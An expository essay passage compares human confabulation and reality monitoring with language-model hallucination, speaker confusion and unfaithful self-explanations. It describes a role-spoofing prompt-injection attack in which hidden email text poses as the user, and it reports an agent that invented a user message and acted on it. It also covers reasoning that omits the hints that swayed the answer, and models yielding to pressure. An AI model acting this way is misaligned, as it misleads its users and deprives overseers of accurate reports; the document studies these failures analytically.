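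This comparison is weak evidence because the models' rates are so spread out that almost any group of patients would match one of them. The trial also admitted only patients who confabulated readily in an interview, and a patient could produce several confabulations about a single item. But the figure shows that the kind of patient who doesn't confabulate about Premont may still do so often about a photograph he half remembers.

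That contrast suggests a narrower prediction. Moscovitch's patient in Toronto admitted when he did not know a place at all, and confabulated about places he recognised but did not know well. A model that behaved the same way would decline questions about unknown names and invent facts about familiar ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with Michael Batkin, a name it did not know, and Andrej Karpathy, a name it did. The experiments on Google's Gemma models also fit the prediction.

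This is the best match between patients and models, and a neurologist could have proposed it before anyone looked inside a model. But training explains it without any comparison to patients. If developers reward a model for declining questions about people it has never come across, it can easily learn to use the familiarity of a name as a cue for whether to answer. That cue misleads it when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. People without brain damage show the pattern too. A student in an oral exam is more likely to bluff about a book he has skimmed than about one he has never heard of.

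### Old habits and famous answers

According to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, most of the false ideas that confabulating patients act on come from real experiences, mainly habits. One patient, a young lawyer with a brain inflammation, searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court.

Such stories can be hard to detect. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a man waiting for a brain scan who told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that he, too, had problems and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

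One explanation of confabulation, which El Haj and colleagues apply to Alzheimer's disease, is that patients remember events but lose their order, and so attach details of one event to another. If the same applies to models, their fabricated answers should consist largely of real facts in the wrong place, and common facts should replace rare ones.

Claude's answer about Karpathy is an example, since it named a famous paper that other people wrote. Marín's "Sydney" as the capital of Australia would be another.

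The way pretraining works leads to the same prediction. Suppose 1,000 sentences in the training text connect a novelist with a city. In 990 the city is Paris, where she lived, and in the other ten it is Lyon, where she was born. A network that keeps the two kinds of sentence apart will give her birthplace as Lyon. But suppose the network blends them, as the trigram models of the 1980s blended sentences about men and women. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂. For the blended sentences, this average is lowest, at about 0.056 using natural logarithms, when the probabilities equal the frequencies, 99% for Paris and 1% for Lyon. Giving each city 50% would raise it to 0.69. Pretraining therefore pushes a network that blends the sentences towards giving her birthplace as Paris.

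Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation would largely exclude this error because the wrong answer hardly varies. The model would output "Paris" about 99 times in 100, so its semantic entropy would be only 0.056. The dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday do meet the definition, but there is no sign that any of them was a common fact that had displaced a rare one. The best-known technical definition therefore covers different errors from the ones that most resemble patients' most common confabulations.

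The clinical finding also includes proportions, such as less than 5% for bizarre stories. Comparing models with patients on this measure would require sorting a large sample of fabricated answers by where their content came from. The grades in AA-Omniscience can't be used for this, because a wrong answer gets the same grade whether it gives a famous name or an invented one. Even if the proportions matched, the result would be hard to interpret, since a network trained to predict ordinary text will seldom produce anything bizarre.

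Errors about time are also hard to compare. Patients like the lawyer mistake the past for the present, and a chatbot may likewise name a minister who has since left office. But the lawyer was surrounded by evidence that she was in hospital, whereas the model has no information about the new minister if its training text ended before the change and nothing in the prompt mentions it. Jackson and colleagues accept that models with older training text are at a disadvantage on recent facts, though fewer than 2% of their original questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025.

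In a standard experiment on how strong associations create false memories, psychologists present a list of related words, such as "travel", "wagon" and "locomotive", and later ask people to recall it. Healthy people often "remember" the word "train", which was not on the list. If brain damage made strong associations more likely to determine what people recall, patients should make this mistake more often than healthy people.

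El Haj and colleagues review mixed results for patients with Alzheimer's disease. Some studies found that patients had more false memories of this kind than healthy people, and one found that they had fewer. In another, patients made more of these errors only when the words most closely associated with the missing word came at the end of the list. One suggestion is that these late words made the missing word feel especially familiar. Another group proposed that the missing word comes to mind while patients hear the list, but that they forget it before they can report it.

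These patients were not chosen because they confabulated, so the experiments provide little evidence about confabulation itself. But the results make it risky to assume that brain damage always favours the common over the rare. Healthy people are also prone to the same error, which is another reason not to treat it as a symptom when a model makes it.

### Personal memories and general knowledge

Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that general knowledge is relatively well preserved in patients who confabulate about their own lives. Even patients with severe memory loss can often give their date of birth and say that they went to school. Some can sensibly discuss what medical breakthroughs to expect in the next ten years. But they cannot recall a particular event from their own past or picture one in their own future.

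The part of this finding about personal memories doesn't apply to models, which have no childhood or holidays to recall. Models fabricate answers most visibly about general knowledge, where the rest of the finding suggests they should rarely do so. Every question in AA-Omniscience is about a public subject such as law, software or medicine.

The questions are so hard that only an expert in the field should know the answer, so a model that gets 58% of them right across 42 topics has far more general knowledge than any patient or doctor. Its errors therefore don't show that its general knowledge is poor, but they do show that we can't assume a fabricated answer will be about something personal.

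A model is more likely to fabricate an answer when it has to rely on its weights than when the answer is in its context. Findings on confabulating patients predict the reverse, if we treat the context as the model's recent experience and the weights as its long-established knowledge. In Triviño and colleagues' trial, patients saw or heard 12 items in each session and had to recall them at once and again ten minutes later. In three such sessions before treatment, they gave about 22 correct responses out of a possible 72, whereas a model with the 12 items in its context can copy them.

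The findings on patients have one apparent success: models are bad at birthdays, dissertation titles and other details of people's lives, as if they had a weak personal memory. But models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it. If the type of fact mattered, as it does in Dalla Barba and La Corte's theory, Einstein's birthday should be as difficult for them as Kalai's.

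Models also do not share the same strengths and weaknesses across subjects. In Jackson and colleagues' results, the leading models in the test's six broad domains came from three different companies. Differences in training data could explain this, though Jackson and colleagues did not examine them. In any case, Moscovitch doubts that personal memory is worse affected in patients.

### Flattering falsehoods

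Fotopoulou found that confabulations tend to flatter the patient. If the same were true of models, their false answers would tend to flatter the model. A model might, for instance, overstate its own test results or credit its maker with another company's invention.

The clinical evidence isn't solid enough to predict what models get wrong. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* notes that doctors a century ago described hospital patients who insisted they had to organise a funeral or resume military duties. These patients were not enjoying themselves, and neither was a lawyer who was looking for her files.

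Work on Alzheimer's disease raises the possibility that the strength of an emotion matters, rather than whether it is pleasant. El Haj and colleagues report that patients remember emotional items better than neutral ones. The emotional items were gifts the researchers offered to patients in one study, and adjectives patients used to describe themselves in another. But emotional memories can be vivid without being accurate. El Haj and colleagues suggest that patients may remember the central part of an emotional event and form false memories about the rest. On this view, a frightening falsehood should be as likely as a flattering one.

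It is also unclear what in a model would correspond to a wish. A researcher can ask a patient's relatives what he used to want and whether his false stories match it, but the only evidence of a model's wish may be the answers that the wish is supposed to explain.

Suppose a researcher asked a model about its own test scores and those of rival models, and found that it overstated only its own. The model could have picked up this bias without any motive, from training on its company's announcements and advertisements, which praise the company's products. Human feedback could have the same effect if the people who judge sample replies prefer a confident assistant.

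The best-documented bias in models is sycophancy, which favours the user instead. A chatbot that invents evidence for a user's pet theory pleases the user, whereas Henry's false stories did nothing to please his interviewer.

### A treatment for confabulation

Triviño and colleagues tested whether patients could learn to confabulate less. From April 2013 to April 2015, their hospital in Granada treated about 500 people with brain injuries, of whom 20 took part. All 20 had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Ten received the treatment and ten went on a waiting list for three weeks.

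The treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks. In each session the patient had to learn 12 items, such as words, news items, pictures of objects or photographs of himself and the therapist. In some sessions he also had to imagine something, such as an animal or an actor. He then tried to recall everything, with hints if necessary, and tried again ten minutes later. For each item, he had to say whether he had seen, heard or imagined it and who had presented it.

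After each round, the therapist pointed out every error in the patient's answers and showed the original material again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told patients to think before answering and said that "not answering is better than guessing". Artificial Analysis puts almost the same advice in its prompt.

The researchers measured the effect with three sessions before the treatment and three after it, all without feedback and using material that did not appear in the treatment. Patients on the waiting list had the same sessions at the start and end of the three weeks. The averages were as follows.

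| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting list, at the start | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, three weeks later | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The treated patients gave nearly 22 fewer confabulations and about 21 more correct answers. They declined to answer slightly less often than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. So their improvement did not come from staying silent, even though the therapist had told them that silence was better than guessing.

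Five of the patients on the waiting list later completed the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. The other five left the hospital before completing it. According to relatives and therapists, all ten patients in the treated group acted on their false beliefs in daily life before treatment, but only one still did so afterwards, and only occasionally.

The effect is large, but the trial was small and its design leaves room for doubt. The researchers did not assign patients at random. They first alternated between the groups, then put patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treated those from elsewhere. The therapist knew who was in which group. The patients on the waiting list received no comparable attention, so part of the benefit could have come from regular sessions with an encouraging therapist. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts.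 The researchers saw three patients again after three months, one after nine months and one after 18 months. The three seen at three months averaged 14.7 confabulations.

Training a model to abstain seems similar, since in both cases the learner gets feedback on its errors and has to apply the lesson to new questions, but the results differ. Abstaining more reduces a model's wrong answers but doesn't add right ones. GPT-5-mini, for example, mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

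Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in September results on the older set of questions. Argon's hallucination rate was 15%, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it answered only 50% of the questions correctly, compared with Astra's 63%. It was also 5 percentage points less accurate than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These models differ in many ways besides their readiness to abstain, so the comparison cannot show how much accuracy a model loses by abstaining. But the results show no sign of the patients' pattern, in which correct answers nearly doubled.

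A closer parallel is getting a model to use knowledge it already has. Triviño and colleagues think their patients' ability to check memories was largely intact but was not being used. Nine sessions could hardly have repaired damaged brain tissue, and scores on standard tests of recall stayed low. Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions are similar, since the right rewording corrects them. DeepSeek's R1 spells a word out before counting its letters, which is roughly what the therapist meant by thinking first.

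Even so, it is hard to see what developers could learn from the trial, since teachers have always told pupils to think before they answer and corrected them when they were wrong. A more distinctive finding is that the patients on the waiting list got worse. After three weeks, they confabulated more and admitted ignorance less often. Triviño and colleagues suspect that leaving patients to confabulate encourages them to do it more. A model does not deteriorate in this way between training runs, because giving wrong answers does not change its weights.

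### The verdicts

| Prediction from patients | Verdict for models | What the statistical account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| They usually admit ignorance | Fails as a general rule | Guessing depends on what training rewards |
| They decline unknown subjects and invent facts about half-known ones | Holds in the few models examined | The same, if familiarity serves as a cue for answering |
| Common facts displace rare ones | Holds in individual cases, but how often is unknown | The same |
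| General knowledge is safer than personal memory | Fails | Rare facts are unsafe, whatever their subject |
| False answers are self-flattering | Cannot be tested, since the clinical finding is disputed | A bias towards whatever raters prefer |
| Correction turns false answers into right ones | Fails for abstention | Penalties lead to fewer attempts |

Both predictions that hold also follow from how developers train models, but several of the errors that models make would surprise someone who knew only about patients.

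Jackson and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's general ability and how often it guesses. The findings on patients might lead one to expect the models that are best at difficult tasks to fabricate the least, since Nahum and colleagues' patients gave more false answers the worse they did on a test of mental flexibility. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a rate of 26%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a rate of 59%, came second in the company's overall ranking of models in November 2026.

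Newer models can also guess more than their predecessors. The guessing rate rose from 4% in Argon to 11% in Carbon, although Carbon had more knowledge, and from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. Patients who recover, by contrast, tend to improve in several respects together.

The wording of a request can affect models far more than findings on patients would predict. Triviño and colleagues needed nine sessions to reduce their patients' confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues got their models to express doubt far more often by adding one instruction to the prompt.

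Finally, some errors depend on details of the training text and the software that have no equivalent in a patient. No theory of memory would have led anyone to count the facts that appear only once in the training text, or to ask a model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

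## Can a model tell its own words from a user's?

People sometimes confuse what they have imagined with what has happened to them. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart reality monitoring. A chatbot needs a similar ability in a long conversation, or it may treat a date it made up as one the user supplied. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested six models for this ability with a task that psychologists use on people.

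### How people tell memory from imagination

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people infer the source of a memory from its qualities. Memories of things seen or heard usually have more detail about sensation, time and place, while memories of things imagined have more traces of the mental work that produced them. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, call this work "cognitive operations". An imagined item that came to mind with little effort leaves few such traces and can be mistaken for a real one.

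The usual test uses pairs of words. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* describes a version in which people study 24 familiar pairs at a time, such as "Bacon and Eggs". Some pairs are complete, while others show only the first letter of the second word, so people have to think of "Eggs" themselves. Later they see the first word again and say whether they saw or imagined the second. According to Ranjan and colleagues, healthy people do well above chance on such tasks but far from perfectly, and they tend to mistake imagined words for ones they saw.

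People with psychosis find this harder. In *Is it inside my head?*, 23 patients with schizophrenia were less accurate than 24 healthy people about the source of words they had imagined, but the groups did not differ significantly on words they had heard. In *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate*, Radaelli, Benedetti and colleagues (2013) studied 98 patients and linked the difficulty to psychosis in mood disorders as well as in schizophrenia.

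The link with confabulation is less clear. Faulty reality monitoring might explain the imaginary journeys of the woman with early Alzheimer's disease. But Dalla Barba's patients, who most often confabulated about old habits, were wrong about when something happened, not about whether they had imagined it. Schnider's reality filter also separates present from past rather than real from imagined. Triviño and colleagues' treatment included practice in reality monitoring, but it had too many other parts to show whether that practice helped.

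### Six models and a list of word pairs

Ranjan and colleagues tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, all of which anyone can download. In each trial, the model received one word, followed by either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with a word of its own. It then had to label the second word "external" if the user had supplied it or "internal" if the model had generated it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

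The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways. In the single-turn version, the model gave the word, the label and the confidence rating in one reply. In the step-by-step version, it gave each in a separate reply. In the delayed version, it went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them, and each question showed only the first word of a pair.

Without a delay, all six models labelled their own words correctly every time. But a model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, and most of the models tended to give that answer. Their accuracy on the user's words varied much more. Llama 3.3 labelled 94% of them correctly in the single-turn arrangement and 100% step by step, but the smaller Gemma labelled only 48% correctly step by step.

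Some of these errors began before the model chose a label. The smaller Gemma failed to copy 63% of the user's words in the single-turn arrangement. Ranjan and colleagues call this a "reading hallucination", which gives "hallucination" another meaning. If the model has replaced the user's word with its own, "internal" is arguably the right label.

After a delay, the models correctly labelled 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues see this as consistent with Johnson and Raye's theory that perceptual details help identify a memory's source. The result can be read differently if one counts all the models' "external" answers, right or wrong.

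| Delayed arrangement | "External" for the user's words | "External" for the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% |

Without feedback, the models usually answered "external" regardless of who had supplied the word. One version of the larger Gemma labeled all its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations. Most of the gap between 76% and 38% therefore comes from the tendency to answer "external", so the gap is weak evidence that models remember the user's words better.

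Psychologists separate such a preference from real discrimination with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of its own words that a model labels "internal", and F is the share of the user's words that it labels the same way. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A model that labels 84% of its own words and 16% of the user's as "internal" has a d′ of about 2. If it uses that label equally often for both, d′ is 0, however many labels are right. Without feedback, d′ was close to 0 for most of the models. The exception was Llama 3.3, which scored 2.0 with ten pairs and 1.6 with twenty.

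### What feedback changed

In half of the delayed conversations, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right. This feedback removed the gap between the two kinds of word, but as the table shows, the main change was that the models answered "external" less often. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 57%.

Individual models changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. With ten pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.3, while the smaller Gemma fell to −0.95, so it tended to call its own words external and the user's internal. Guessing would give a d′ near zero, so Gemma must have detected some difference between them.

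The design of the feedback may have contributed to this reversal. While the model worked through the pairs, each message described the type of the previous pair and then presented the next one, so each answer appeared in the same message as the wrong pair. With five pairs of each kind in random order, neighbouring pairs differ five times out of nine, so a model that matched each description to the pair in the same message would be wrong slightly more often than right. That could explain part of Gemma's reversal, though probably not all of it.

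Feedback also changed how well the models' confidence indicated whether they were right. If Llama 3.3's confidence were a useful guide, it would be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one more than half the time. With feedback and ten pairs, it was higher only 34% of the time, although the model had become more accurate. This figure combines the model's own words and the user's, however, and for the user's words alone, Llama's confidence became a better guide. Across all six models, on a scale from 1 to 6, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it, differences too small to help anyone decide which answers to trust.

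After a delay, the models preferred to answer "external", much as healthy people tend to mistake imagined words for ones they have seen. The models also did poorly on their own words, like the patients with schizophrenia. But the same models preferred "internal" without a delay, so the preference seems to depend on how the researchers asked the question. Related words also affected the models differently from people. People are more likely to mistake a related word for one they have seen because it comes to mind easily, whereas the models copied related words slightly more accurately.

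### Is it a failure of memory?

Unlike a person in the word-pair experiment, a model can in effect look at the list again, because the whole conversation is in its context. To answer correctly, it only has to find the earlier message with the first word and check whether the second word was there or blank. A person with a printed transcript could do the same, and that wouldn't test their memory.

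Part of the conversation might have dropped out of the context. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in a program called Ollama with its default context window size. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default ranges from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory. A long conversation with feedback might exceed the smallest default, but one with ten pairs and no feedback should fit easily. Most models had a d′ close to 0 in those shorter conversations too.

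The models may have failed to look up the right message or misunderstood the question. The instructions were terse and rather confusing. The model had also typed the second word itself in both cases, copying it in one and inventing it in the other. Ranjan and colleagues did not ask the models what the second word had been. If a model could name the word but not say who had supplied it, that would suggest a specific problem with identifying sources. Without this check, "failure of reality monitoring" describes the results but doesn't explain them.

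### Do larger models confuse speakers?

Ranjan and colleagues did not test any of the leading models, and it seems no one has published a repeat of their experiment on them. Their results are mixed on whether larger models do better. Llama 3.3 did far better than the others, but Llama 4, which has more weights in total, did no better than much smaller models on several measures. Llama 4 uses only part of its network for each token, and Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the size of the active part is what matters, though six models are too few to tell.

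Security research offers better evidence about large models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which read web pages and emails while working for a user. An attacker can send an email containing hidden text that looks like a message from the user. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5 carried out harmful tasks about as often when the request was hidden in this way (29.7% of tasks) as when it came from the user (28.6%).

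A model should be able to avoid this mistake. The software starts each message with a special token that nobody can type, followed by the sender's role, so the model only needs to check the most recent marker. To find out what models rely on instead, Edelman and colleagues asked them whether a snippet came from a tool, such as a web search. In some conversations, the researchers made the content misleading by pasting several people's messages into one. In others, they surrounded random web text with imitation markers. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the imitation markers did.

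This resembles Johnson and Raye's account in that models also judge who said something partly by its characteristics. But people have to do this because their memories have no labels, whereas a model's context does. Edelman and colleagues attribute the errors to training. In ordinary conversations, the style, the general layout and the real markers all indicate the same sender, so a model can predict the text well without learning to rely on the markers alone. When they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of deception, it remained largely vulnerable to the other.

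These errors occurred because somebody set out to deceive the model, but confusion also occurs without an attacker. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's programming agent to list the typos in an article. It found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is" and published the article. When Dwyer objected, it replied "no that was your message!" In *Edward James Young's Shortform*, users report that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 sometimes wrote messages beginning "Human:" and then acted on them.

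In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) at first blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's text as the user's. If so, the model correctly read a false label. Readers then reported similar problems with other models and programs, often in very long conversations, which makes that explanation less certain. A few striking cases can't show how common the problem is.

*Mine or Yours?* (2026) describes a more artificial experiment, in which researchers connected one model directly to another's internal memory. Each model had its own assignment, such as giving priority to the fastest delivery. The receiving model never described its partner's assignment as its own without the connection, but two models did so in about 49% of their answers once connected. When the researchers doubled the weight of the partner's memory, those rates rose to 96% and 85%. Naming the partner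 explicitly in the transferred memory hardly helped.

### Recognising a style

A model could also recognise its own text without any record of having written it, as a person might recognise an old essay by its style. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines this ability, self-recognition, as recognising one's own traces without help from the context. Self-recognition differs from reality monitoring, and the evidence for it is mixed.

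In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then asked every model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right just over 10% of the time, about as often as by chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

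In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B identified its own one-sentence summaries as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and almost never did so for human ones. But the probability was about as high for summaries by the version of the model without chatbot training. When G. had the model write as a pirate, it later identified the result as its own with a probability of only 0.05. It seems to recognise the usual style of a chatbot like itself, which would let it tell its text from a journalist's but perhaps not from another chatbot's.

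*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found evidence of something closer to reality monitoring. The researchers told the same Llama model to think of a food and describe it, but they started its answer with the words "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model could report that somebody else had inserted the opening. The researchers then replaced its internal record of the question with the record of a question about haggis, and it stopped reporting the insertion. The model was apparently comparing the text with what it would otherwise have written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism. These experiments used very simple requests, and G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the leading ones.

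### What the comparison with people contributed

Ranjan and colleagues write that nobody had tested reality monitoring in language models before, though others had come close. A month earlier, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) described asking eight models whether they had written all of their previous turns, and security researchers had arrived at the question of who said what independently of psychology. But the combination of self-generated and supplied words, a delay and confidence ratings does seem to be new, and it came directly from research on human memory. By Hesse's standard, the comparison with human memory was useful because it suggested something to measure.

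It has been less useful as an explanation. Models seem better at identifying the user's words mostly because they tend to give one answer, and what is known about larger models' errors fits an explanation based on their training. A better test would ask for both the second word and its source, and would include current models.

Even perfect reality monitoring would not prevent most fabricated answers, such as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday. It would matter later in the conversation, if the model mistook one of those dates for something Kalai had told it.

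## Are a model's explanations of its own behaviour confabulated?

"Confabulation" can also mean sincerely giving a false reason for something one did, a wider sense that has little to do with memory. Healthy people do this too. This sense might suit chatbots even though they have no personal past to misremember, because they readily explain their own answers when users ask.

Hirstein's definition covers both senses, because the ill-grounded claim need not be about the past. Bortolotti, writing about everyday choices, says that people usually know what they chose but not what caused the choice, so they explain it badly and often adopt further ill-founded beliefs. She thinks a bad explanation can still be better than none, because it helps people see themselves as competent and coherent.

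### Reasons that people make up

The most famous examples come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. A patient's left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When he pointed to matching cards, his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The left hemisphere also controls speech, but it had no information about the snow. When the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient replied that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken coop, although he could have said that he didn't know.

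In another test, a patient who could read with his right hemisphere stood up when that hemisphere saw the command "stand up". According to *A little history goes a long way*, he explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. *Creative brains* describes it as a system that cannot tolerate uncertainty.

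This evidence comes from a few people whose brains may have reorganised before or after surgery. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, reports that the operation divides the brain less completely than early studies suggested, and that control of action seems to stay largely unified. This finding matters more for the idea of two minds in one head than for the patient's story about the chicken coop, which was false either way. But the story doesn't establish a drive to explain, because the patient was answering a direct question, and most people feel obliged to say something when an experimenter asks why they did something.

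In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published similar evidence from healthy people. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation, which doesn't require an interpreter, is that people who explain their own behaviour look for a plausible cause, often one their culture supplies, and don't observe the real one. If so, a stranger should come up with the same reasons. In one experiment, participants read about a job applicant and judged her intelligence, her likeability and two other qualities. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk.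 Participants then rated how much each fact had influenced each judgement, and other people, who had not read the application, guessed how much each would.

The participants and the outsiders gave very similar ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about what affected judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where the participants' ratings correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how much the participants liked the applicant, their ratings correlated with the real effects at −0.31, and the outsiders' guesses were no more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

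Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found that participants did have some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether shoppers knew what had caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. That limits what the study proves about introspection, but the shoppers still gave wrong reasons.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme had continued this work. They continued it with a method called choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph before asking why they had chosen it. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice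 they had not made.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice a swap but don't mention it. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84% after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people never mentioned any swaps, and nine of them had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them.

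People who know that a picture isn't the one they chose, but explain the choice anyway, are playing along rather than confabulating, because they don't believe what they say. The swaps were easier to notice than in the original experiment, since there was no sleight of hand and each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds. The results therefore don't show how many of the original participants were playing along, but they do show that a participant's failure to mention a swap is poor evidence that they didn't notice it.

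### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers with its written explanation of how it did so. They asked it for 36 + 59 and traced the internal features behind its answer, 95.

The model had used two routes at once. On the approximate route, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, which dealt only with the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated one for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

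When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method that schools teach, writing that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The explanation is only partly false, because the model seems to have memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, as schoolchildren do. But the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found that the model had used the same features as before.

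The evidence for the last-digit route is good. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add because adding helped it predict numbers, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. The training didn't require its explanation to match the method it uses.

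### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text is in the context when the model produces its answer, so it can influence the answer, though it may still omit the factors that mattered most.

Researchers usually test this by introducing something that sways a model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples whose correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions and generally gave other reasons for choosing it, much as the shoppers had done with the stockings.

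*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of a model that reasons in writing.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only about a third. These figures may include cases where the model mentioned the hint without giving it as the reason for its answer.

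Measured faithfulness also depends on the method used to judge the reasoning, so a single percentage means little without the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that another language model judged the reasoning faithful in 69.7% of cases, while a method based partly on keywords put the figure at 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

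*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful on tasks where the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, models keep writing long after the answer is settled.

Most of these omissions don't look like confabulation. In the largest group, the model mentions the hint in its reasoning and leaves it out only from its answer, which is more like selective reporting. The 11.8% of cases that never mention the hint are more like the stocking study, but the count doesn't show that the model gave a false reason.

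### Planted choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested both people and models for choice blindness. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies, and the researcher secretly swapped some of the replies before asking participants to explain their choices. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Fifteen models did a similar task, and the researcher then calmly told them they had preferred the other reply. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

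The models' earlier choices were still in the context, so this doesn't show that models know themselves better than people do. When the models first gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, even though it could still read its choice. Six models still detected the false attribution almost every time. When the researcher instead described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, they gave in at a median rate of 91%, which looks more like compliance than failure to notice what they had chosen.

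*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) comes closer to the split-brain patient's explanation about the chicken coop. The researchers used random sampling to pick a model's choice in a game, then included that choice in the conversation. The models kept to it in about 99% of the continuations and made up reasons for it. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models reported the supplied reason.

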